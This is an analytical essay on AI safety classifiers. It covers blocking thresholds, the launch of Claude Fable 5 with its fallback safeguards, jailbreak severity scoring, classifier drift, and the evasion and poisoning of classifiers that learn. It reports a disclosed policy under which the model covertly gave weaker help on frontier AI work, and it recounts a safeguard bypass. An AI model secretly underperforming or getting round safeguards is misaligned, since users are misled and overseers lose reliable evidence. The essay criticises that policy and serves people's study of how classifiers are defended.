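If allowing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, then allowing a request with a 1% chance of being harmful is about ten times as bad, on average, as blocking it. The safety margin consists of requests like this one, which are probably harmless but still above the line for blocking. Users will see these blocks as mistakes, even though the classifier is working as its operator intended.

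A false block does less harm if a weaker model answers instead, because the harmless user loses only the difference between the two answers. If that makes a false block a tenth as harmful, the line drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, so an operator with a good fallback model can justify blocking far more requests. A miss also does less harm if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

A classifier's score usually differs from the *p* in this rule, because training sets are often half harmful while live traffic is nearly all harmless. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a text reaches the 0.1% line when it is about ten times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and well calibrated on them, would give that text a score of about 0.91. A request with that score is therefore 99.9% likely to be harmless,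 though an operator who blocks everything above 0.91 may think the threshold is lenient.

Developers can block fewer harmless requests either by raising the line or by training a classifier that tells requests apart better. If a classifier can't distinguish between 10,000 similar requests, 20 of them harmful, each has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. At a ratio of 1,000, where one miss counts as much as 1,000 false blocks, the classifier blocks them all. Raising the line above 0.2% would allow the 9,980 harmless requests, but the 20 misses would count as much as 20,000 false blocks. A better classifier might place 19 of the harmful requests in a group of 1,000 and leave one among the other 9,000. It would block the first group and allow the second, which reduces false blocks from 9,980 to 981 but misses one harmful request.

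### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger safety margin than it had used for any earlier model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user got a notice.

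Anthropic chose the wide margin because it estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would delay the general release by weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in biology. It also began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly so that it could find false positives and correct them later.

In early tests for misses, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no single harmful request about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

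Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions wrongly interrupted was lower. But an average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on the people interrupted most. If 4% of sessions were about security or biology and all of them triggered the safeguards, the average could still be under 5%, while the model would be close to useless for that work.

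Some security researchers reported a similar experience. SC World quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said that even asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so blocking that request was at best part of the margin. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

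#### A restriction that users could not see

The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would see no sign that an answer had been weakened. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

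Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make these safeguards visible.

The critics had a strong case, even though the restriction affected few requests. Someone who sees a block can rephrase, complain or use another model, but someone who gets a weakened answer may rely on it, which makes a false positive more harmful. They also have no reason to report the error, so Anthropic would have lost much of the evidence it needed to correct the classifier.

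A second complaint came from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Notifying users did not resolve this complaint, because he objected to the restricted category itself.

#### The Amazon report and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government banned foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

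Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

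Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given the researchers access to routine defensive work, which the classifier blocked only as part of the safety margin.

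The margin has a second use. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, and if the classifier also blocks a band of nearly harmless requests, a small jailbreak will probably unlock something in that band rather than anything dangerous. A wide margin will therefore produce more reported bypasses that don't matter much. But an outsider who sees one bypass can't easily tell whether it is isolated or a first step towards a serious one, so the government's worry had some basis.

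Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, and the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

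The update is hard to justify by the harm it prevented alone. If attackers could get the same output from a dozen other models, a missed request added almost no harm, and Anthropic was burdening programmers for very little extra safety. But the company also had to consider the effects of keeping the model offline, and it developed the new classifier in close cooperation with the government. The line between blocked and allowed requests was therefore based on what it took to get the model back online as well as on an estimate of harm.

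The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards, which had prompted the ban, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the company had good reason to publicise it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

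#### A narrower biology classifier

The biology classifier changed in the opposite direction. For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It widened that set for Fable 5 because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research, and because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for this task.

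The wording of a biology request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the same pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks everything about pathogens and toxins will also block a lot of medical research.

The 7 August update, which used the rewritten constitution described earlier, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give clinicians more support. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

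The 85% reduction doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Some of it came from new rules exempting certain topics, and some came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The figure also covers all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. As for requests the classifier should have caught but missed, Anthropic said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

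The number of additional misses wasn't published, but it matters more than the fall in fallbacks. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless request, one additional miss would cancel the benefit of restoring 1,000 harmless requests. The ratio is presumably much higher for biological weapons, where Anthropic says the harm could be catastrophic. The update may well have done more good than harm, since questions about blood results are very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but a fall in fallbacks can't show that it did.

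### Which jailbreaks to fix first

The export controls also showed that there was no agreed way to decide how urgently a company must respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
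| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One or two prompts are enough |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

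Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one. This also explains why adding the scores is reasonable. If each point multiplies the risk, adding points amounts to multiplying the factors, much as expected harm depends on the damage per attack times the number of attacks.

The Log4Shell example shows why capability gain comes first. A jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw would have warranted an urgent update in December 2021, but today it scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

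A hurried fix tends to block more harmless requests. Suppose a company could release a crude classifier today that wrongly blocks 20,000 more requests a day, or wait a week for a version that adds hardly any false blocks. Using the crude version for that week would add 140,000 false blocks. If one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, releasing it early is worthwhile only if the jailbreak would otherwise produce more than 140 harmful answers during the week. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. When a jailbreak is less serious, developers have time to collect harmless examples and test the new classifier on them.

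Based on Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon bypass would probably have ranked at or near CJS-0, which would not have justified a hurried retraining. The scale might have helped the company argue this in June. It would not have settled the disagreement, because someone still has to score the capability gain, and the developer that runs the comparison benefits from a low score. The rule against lowering a level protects against later pressure, but it doesn't correct a score that was too low from the start.

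A level can also go out of date. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but the score rises to the maximum once someone posts it online. The capability gain can fall when a more capable rival model is released, even if nobody has fixed the classifier. A company that uses the scale to set priorities would have to rescore its open findings regularly.

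### From Fable 5.1 to a pause on releases

Anthropic has moved the line several times since August. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) describes changes to the safeguards as a response to customer feedback. The accompanying system card says Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity. Anthropic also allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. By its count, the cyber safeguards now wrongly block 60% fewer requests.

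A wider margin and fewer false positives can go together. A better classifier leaves fewer harmless requests above the line, even if the operator has lowered it, as in the example of the 10,000 requests. Allowing vulnerability searches may also have reduced false positives, since this common task was no longer blocked.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post, draws attention to a rare measurement of what the safeguards cost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. The tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo found none about security. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the difference, but Anthropic itself attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber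 safeguards intervened". The 5.1 points are therefore closer to the price of the old classifier than of the new one.

When a request is blocked, the fallback model may still give a harmful answer, a risk that the simple cost rule leaves out. In one of Anthropic's attack tests, the safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through those answers, and none came through the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 itself gave. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fallback model, which received the most suspicious requests. Still, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. An operator should include that harm when weighing whether to block a request.

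Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research.

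Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which is much harder to check than the fall in blocks.

For much of the work that is still blocked, Anthropic is relying on checks of who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In the cost rule, verification changes *p*. The same question might have a 1% chance of being harmful from an anonymous account and a 0.01% chance from a vetted hospital laboratory. A threshold of 0.1% would then block the first request and allow the second.

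Google may have made its filters stricter over the same period, but the evidence is thin. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a small blog, collects forum complaints that after an update in late August, the Gemini app began refusing harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to the Markdown text format. It also reports that the app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86. Complaints and ratings can show that users were annoyed, but not how often the filter was wrong or whether Google had moved a threshold, retrained a classifier or changed the main model.

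By the end of November, Anthropic had decided that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quotation comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei says that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve the classifiers.

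In June, Anthropic had faced a similar choice and released the model with a wide margin instead of waiting. Under the cost rule, that may not work indefinitely, because a missed harmful request does more damage as models become more capable. The line then has to drop, so each release needs either a wider margin or a better classifier. A wider margin also catches only harmful requests that score at least slightly higher than ordinary ones. If a well-disguised request scores no higher than a question about cooking, a line low enough to stop it would block almost everything, and the operator has to improve the classifier or hold back the model.

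## How a classifier drifts as it is updated

Anthropic deliberately moved its line between blocked and allowed requests. A classifier's decisions can also gradually diverge from what its operator wants without anyone intending it, which engineers call drift. This can happen because users start sending different messages, the right label for a message changes, or an update that fixes one problem causes another.

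### What drift is

Let *X* be a text and *y* its correct label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution p_t(X, y) gives the probability that the service receives a particular text with a particular label at time *t*. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times as any difference between the joint distributions:

p_t0(X, y) ≠ p_t1(X, y)

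The joint distribution has two factors:

p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X)

The first, p(X), describes the traffic, or how often each text arrives. The second, p(y | X), is the chance that a given text is harmful. Gama and colleagues call a change in p(X) virtual drift and a change in p(y | X) real drift. Their example is a reader who follows property news while looking for a home. If the site publishes more articles about houses, only the traffic has changed. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the same articles are no longer relevant, so their correct label has changed.

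Virtual drift can still raise the error rate. Suppose a classifier misjudges 1% of ordinary prose and 10% of computer code. If code grows from 5% to 30% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7%, even though the classifier judges every text as before.

With safety classifiers, real drift can come from a change in what a text means or in the standard the operator applies to it. A harmless phrase may turn into slang for a drug, so the same message becomes a different request. Or the phrase may keep its meaning while the operator rewrites the rules. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases. To separate them, an operator can have people relabel old texts, once under the old rules and once under the new ones. If the label under the old rules differs from the original label, the meaning has changed, and if the two new labels differ from each other, the standard has changed.

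Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured the effect of changing a written policy while the traffic and the classifiers stayed the same. They added a clause that makes it a violation for a chatbot to agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two classifiers trained only to detect harmful content caught about 12 percentage points fewer of these violations than of the kinds they had learned. A third, WildGuard, had learned a similar rule in training and caught 91% of them.

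The definition of drift by Gama and colleagues describes the data and leaves out the classifier. If g_t(X) is the verdict of the version in use at time *t*, its error rate is the probability that this verdict is wrong:

error_t = Pr[g_t(X) ≠ y], for (X, y) drawn from p_t

The error rate can therefore rise while the traffic, the meanings and the rules all stay the same, because an update has replaced g_t.

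### What an update can damage

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so training it on new examples can overwrite what it learned from old ones. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) reports this for classifiers that recognise AI-generated images. When the researchers repeatedly tuned a detector only on images from the newest generators, it adapted well to them but became much worse at recognising images from older generators. Mixing stored old examples into each update, a method called replay, greatly reduced the forgetting.

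Forgetting is easy to overlook if the forgotten category is small. In this hypothetical test of 10,000 texts, an update makes a classifier slightly better at almost everything:

| | Texts | Correct before the update | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,000 | 7,840 (98%) | 7,880 (98.5%) |
| Malware | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |
| Fraud | 900 | 810 (90%) | 820 (91%) |
| Weapons | 100 | 90 (90%) | 20 (20%) |
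| All | 10,000 | 9,640 (96.4%) | 9,640 (96.4%) |

Accuracy is unchanged, and the F1 score falls only from 90.9 to 90.7. But the classifier now misses four in five requests about weapons, which may be the most important category.

Sangfor's guardrail went through a milder version of this. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, its score on the moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022 fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in an update that taught it about gambling. Its average over six general test sets rose from 86.2 to 86.4 in the same update. Two updates later, its score on OpenAI's set was back up to 76.76.

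An update can also make a classifier block too much or too little. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 labelled examples after it had begun missing disinformation. The share of harmful texts it caught rose by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five training runs it blocked more harmless texts than the researchers' limit allowed. Anthropic's quick retraining in 2025 also raised false positives on biology questions. When most of the new examples are attacks that the classifier missed, it can learn to catch them partly by flagging more content of every kind. An update based mainly on complaints about wrongful blocks would make it flag less.

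#### Learning from its own labels

Human labels are slow and expensive, so an operator may use the current classifier, or a related model, to label the next version's training data. Suppose the classifier always allows one kind of scam. It will label every example of that scam as harmless, and the next version will learn to allow it more confidently. If the classifier also labels the test set, the new version's mistake will be scored as correct.

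Sangfor avoids the simplest form of this loop, because its deployed classifier doesn't label the training data. But if the language models that write and check the examples share a blind spot, the guardrail could still inherit it.

A similar loop is documented in toxicity research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, a free Google service that scores how toxic a text is. Researchers used its scores to label data, to filter the text that language models learned from, and to grade the finished models. A language model could therefore score well partly because it shared Perspective's mistakes. This evidence covers how researchers used one tool, so it doesn't show how quickly a safety classifier would get worse by learning from its own verdicts.

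#### Updating the model underneath

A classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does, can fail when the company updates the main model but not the classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated such updates by adding noise to a toxicity classifier's input embeddings. At a noise level of 0.028, the classifier did no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

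The experiment used artificial noise, which may not resemble the changes in a real model update. The noise was also larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues say that a noise level of 0.02 turns the embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula for Gaussian noise adds noise of that size to each of roughly 900 coordinates, which together would turn it by about 30 degrees. The result is a good reason to retest such a classifier whenever the main model changes, but it is weak evidence that small updates usually break it.

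### Negative flips

Two versions can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old version judged it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in a test set of *N* examples:

NFR = (number of inputs that were right before and are wrong now) / N

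In the weapons example, at least 70 of the 10,000 texts are negative flips, but the total doesn't show them because at least 70 corrections elsewhere offset them.

Negative flips can occur even if nobody changes the training data. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but their answers differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences were new mistakes, replacing one classifier with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of images. Replacing a much older and weaker design with a better one still caused negative flips on 3% of images.

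Users notice these flips more than they notice a change in average performance. If an update blocks a request that a security team makes every day, the team doesn't benefit from the same update correcting a mistake on someone else's request.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips with focal distillation, which penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with a larger penalty on examples the old model classified correctly. In one experiment, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate hardly changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks, because a new version may also misclassify manipulated inputs that the old one classified correctly.

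An operator can look for negative flips without labelling all the traffic first. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring how often consecutive versions disagree:

D = Pr[g_t(X) ≠ g_{t+1}(X)]

If the only verdicts are "block" and "allow", every disagreement between two versions of a classifier is either a correction or a negative flip. Reviewers looking for negative flips can therefore ignore the conversations on which the versions agree. If the versions disagree on 0.1% of 10 million conversations, reviewers have 10,000 to sample from. The sample would not include harmful conversations that both versions allow.

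### The Perspective API

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the Perspective API in 2017. The service returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, because slurs and coded language change and an early version gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update.

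Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested how this had affected published results. In February 2023, they rescored the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose creators had scored them before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

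They also rescored existing answers from the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. The share of answers counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its answers were the same.

Since the texts stayed the same, these changes came from the scoring service. Determining whether the service had improved would require fresh human labels for the prompts whose classification changed. The rankings were unreliable either way, because some models were scored with an older version of Perspective and others with a newer one. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark's owners should rescore every model.

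Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still study those scores after the service closes. They won't be able to score new text or check which version produced an old result.

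### Detecting drift over time

An operator can see what an update changed by comparing two versions of the classifier, but has to track one version over time to notice changes in the traffic or in what texts mean.

#### Comparing error rates

The drift detection method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps a running error rate. After *i* labelled verdicts, p_i is the share that were wrong, and its standard deviation is

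σ_i = √[p_i(1 − p_i) / i]

DDM remembers p_min and σ_min, the values from the moment when p_i + σ_i was lowest. It warns the operator when

p_i + σ_i ≥ p_min + 2σ_min

and signals drift when the left side reaches p_min + 3σ_min. Suppose a classifier has been wrong on 2% of 10,000 labelled verdicts and its error rate then doubles to 4%. DDM would signal drift after roughly 1,600 more labelled verdicts, because the good early results hold the running average down.

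ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old results. It keeps a window *W* of recent verdicts and tries splitting it into an older part, W₀, and a newer part, W₁. If their average error rates differ by more than ε_cut, it drops the older part. Gama and colleagues give the limit as

ε_cut = √[(1 / 2m) · ln(4|W| / δ)]

where |W| is the number of verdicts in the window, *m* is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the two parts, and δ sets how readily ADWIN reports a change. With δ at the suggested 0.2 and 1,000 verdicts in each part, the error rates must differ by 7.3 percentage points. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, ADWIN would need about 17,000 labelled verdicts in each part.

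Both detectors also made mistakes when *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested them on artificial data streams. At its usual settings, DDM raised false alarms in 80% of the runs in which nothing had changed. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. Neither can distinguish a change in the traffic from a change in the correct labels, because both kinds of change can raise the error rate. The difference affects whether an operator should retrain the classifier. When only the traffic had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

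Because harmful requests are so rare, the overall error rate is a poor measure of drift. In the earlier example, a classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in 10 million and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. If it suddenly caught only 500, its overall error rate would rise from 0.0505% to 0.055%, and the operator would need millions of labels to notice. In the example with the forgotten weapons category, the total error rate doesn't change, so neither DDM nor ADWIN would signal anything. Operators therefore need to monitor misses and wrongful blocks separately, ideally for each category.

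#### Watching the scores

Classifier scores are available at once and need no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample by means of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D_w = max over s of |F_w(s) − F_ref(s)|

F_w(s) is the share of the latest *w* scores that are no higher than *s*, and F_ref(s) is the same share in the reference sample. In 800 test runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change, this monitor detected 86.8% of the changes. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 texts on average to detect a change.

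That is fast, but most of the new texts in these tests were harmful, while the reference texts were harmless. In an attack on a large service, harmful requests would be a much smaller share of traffic. If they rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they could move D_w by at most 0.0009, while chance alone moves it by about 0.1 with windows of 100 scores. The monitor also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic when Leong had not recalibrated it on similar traffic.

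A new disguise may barely change the scores, because the classifier scores the disguised requests as low as harmless ones. Sandoval and Topcu therefore trained small probes on a classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict missed harm, and the other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict blocked something harmless. A running test signals drift when high estimates become more common than they were in normal traffic.

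They tested it by slowly mixing texts from one new category of harm at a time into recorded traffic. The monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, but also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without any change. Half the alarms came only after the new category had grown to at least 11.5% of the traffic, by which point about 420 of its texts would have arrived. A score-based monitor like Leong's also detected every change, slightly later than the probes but with no false alarms.

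A monitor can also become less sensitive to attacks as it is updated. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest attack category to the reference traffic that counted as normal. Two of the five series of attacks they ran this way ended with a new category that raised no alarm. In the longest series, attacks eventually made up more than half of the "normal" traffic. An operator has to update the reference sometimes, or an old change will keep setting off alarms, but each update makes similar changes harder to detect later.

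#### Testing on fixed texts

If a classifier's score on a fixed set of labelled texts falls after an update, the update is responsible, because changes in traffic cannot affect the score. *RADE* recommends pairing this fixed set with a fresh one that reflects new traffic, because a fixed set contains only known problems.

Small categories need more test texts than operators may expect. If a classifier catches 90% of 100 weapons requests, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the test would show a drop to 20% but could easily miss a drop to 85%. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, each repair had to pass a test on 300 labelled texts, with a tolerance of 5 points. The standard error for the share of harmful texts caught was 3 to 7 points, so some close cases passed or failed by chance.

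#### When labels come late or never

Error-rate monitors can't detect drift until someone has established which verdicts were wrong. Oda's detector, which compares the traffic and its labels separately, detected real drift after about 1,300 texts when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 texts late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 texts late. Labels for a safety classifier often arrive much later than that, and for most blocked requests the operator never learns what the user wanted.

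A monitor that doesn't use labels can react sooner, but its alarms are harder to interpret. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that virtual drift can be detected without labels, whereas real drift typically requires them. If an old phrase acquires a harmful meaning but appears as often as before, the classifier's scores stay the same. If a big news story changes what people talk about, the scores may shift a lot even though the classifier still works well.

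Fixed test sets come with labels, but people have to relabel them whenever the rules change.

### Retraining from the base or continuing from the last version

An operator who finds drift can train a new classifier from the original base model on all the data they have kept, or continue training the current version. Retraining from the base model takes more computing, but the training data again includes every old category. Once the operator removes the data from a bad update, that update also no longer affects later versions. Continuing is quicker and needs fewer examples, but any damage from one update carries over into the next.

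Sangfor's guardrail provides the best evidence for retraining from the base. After the sixth update, its scores on the five threats it had learned earlier were all within 0.6 points of its scores when it first learned them. (The paper's overview says each round starts from the previous version, but its account of the training and its discussion of the results both say each starts from the base.) Sangfor didn't train a second guardrail from the previous version each time for comparison, so some of this stability may have come from its carefully balanced data.

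AdaptiveGuard provides evidence for continuing to update a classifier. In further tests, Yang and colleagues updated AdaptiveGuard on new attacks in two ways. The usual method, which trains only a small set of added weights, left it with a median F1 score of 85.2 on ordinary prompts, while updating all the weights left it with 80.0. Both methods reached a median detection rate of 100% on the new attacks.

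The score of 80.0 may mean that full retraining on attacks alone produced a classifier that blocks nearly everything. The ordinary test prompts included 640 harmful and 314 harmless ones. If the F1 score treats harmful prompts as the positive class, a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 80.3 and also catch every new attack. The paper doesn't give the false positive rate, which would show whether this happened.

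In those tests, Yang and colleagues reset AdaptiveGuard before each new type of attack. In a separate run, they updated one classifier on ten types in a row, and it detected 100% of each type. They conclude that it remembered the earlier attacks, but the run can't show whether it forgot any, because they tested each type only after the updates for that type and did not retest the first after training on the tenth.

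The evidence therefore supports retraining from the base when an operator wants to keep many old categories, although none of these studies compared the two methods on the same classifier and data. However, retraining can produce negative flips even when every category's score stays the same. Focal distillation might reduce them, but Yan, Xiong and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. Sangfor reports only totals, such as F1 scores and false positive rates, and flips that cancel out don't change these totals.

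Whichever method they choose, operators need to limit how much worse each update can make the classifier. A developer of the guard model HaloGuard, who is seeking money on the funding site Manifund to study repeated updates, proposes to allow at most a one-point rise in false positives and a two-point fall in the detection of older attacks. But if an operator compares each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lose two points would all be approved, and together they could take detection of older attacks from 90% to 80%.

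Sandoval and Topcu often avoided changing the classifier. When their monitor signalled drift, they first retrained the small probes, which can reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. This brought performance back within their limits in 79 of 100 cases, usually with 600 labels or fewer. They fine-tuned the classifier itself in one of the remaining cases, the disinformation update that blocked too many harmless texts. They then retrained the probe for the new version, and the combination met the original limits in all five training runs. The method requires access to the classifier's internal activations, so a customer who receives only a score from someone else's service can't use it.

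## How people game a classifier that learns

Some changes in a classifier's traffic are deliberate, because people who want a harmful answer reword their requests until the classifier lets them through. If the operator retrains the classifier on what users send, people can also try to influence what the next version learns.

### Evasion, poisoning and honest rewording

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by when they happen. Evasion happens while the classifier is in use. The attacker changes an input so that the classifier misjudges it, but the classifier stays the same. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters data to make the next version worse.

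The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the damage they do. An integrity violation produces the result the attacker wants, such as letting a harmful request through. An availability attack makes the system less useful to everyone else, for instance by causing it to block so many harmless requests that people stop using it. Poisoning can do either kind of damage.

An adaptive classifier is more vulnerable to poisoning than a static one because some of its training data comes from users. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift. An attacker who can influence the readings used for retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

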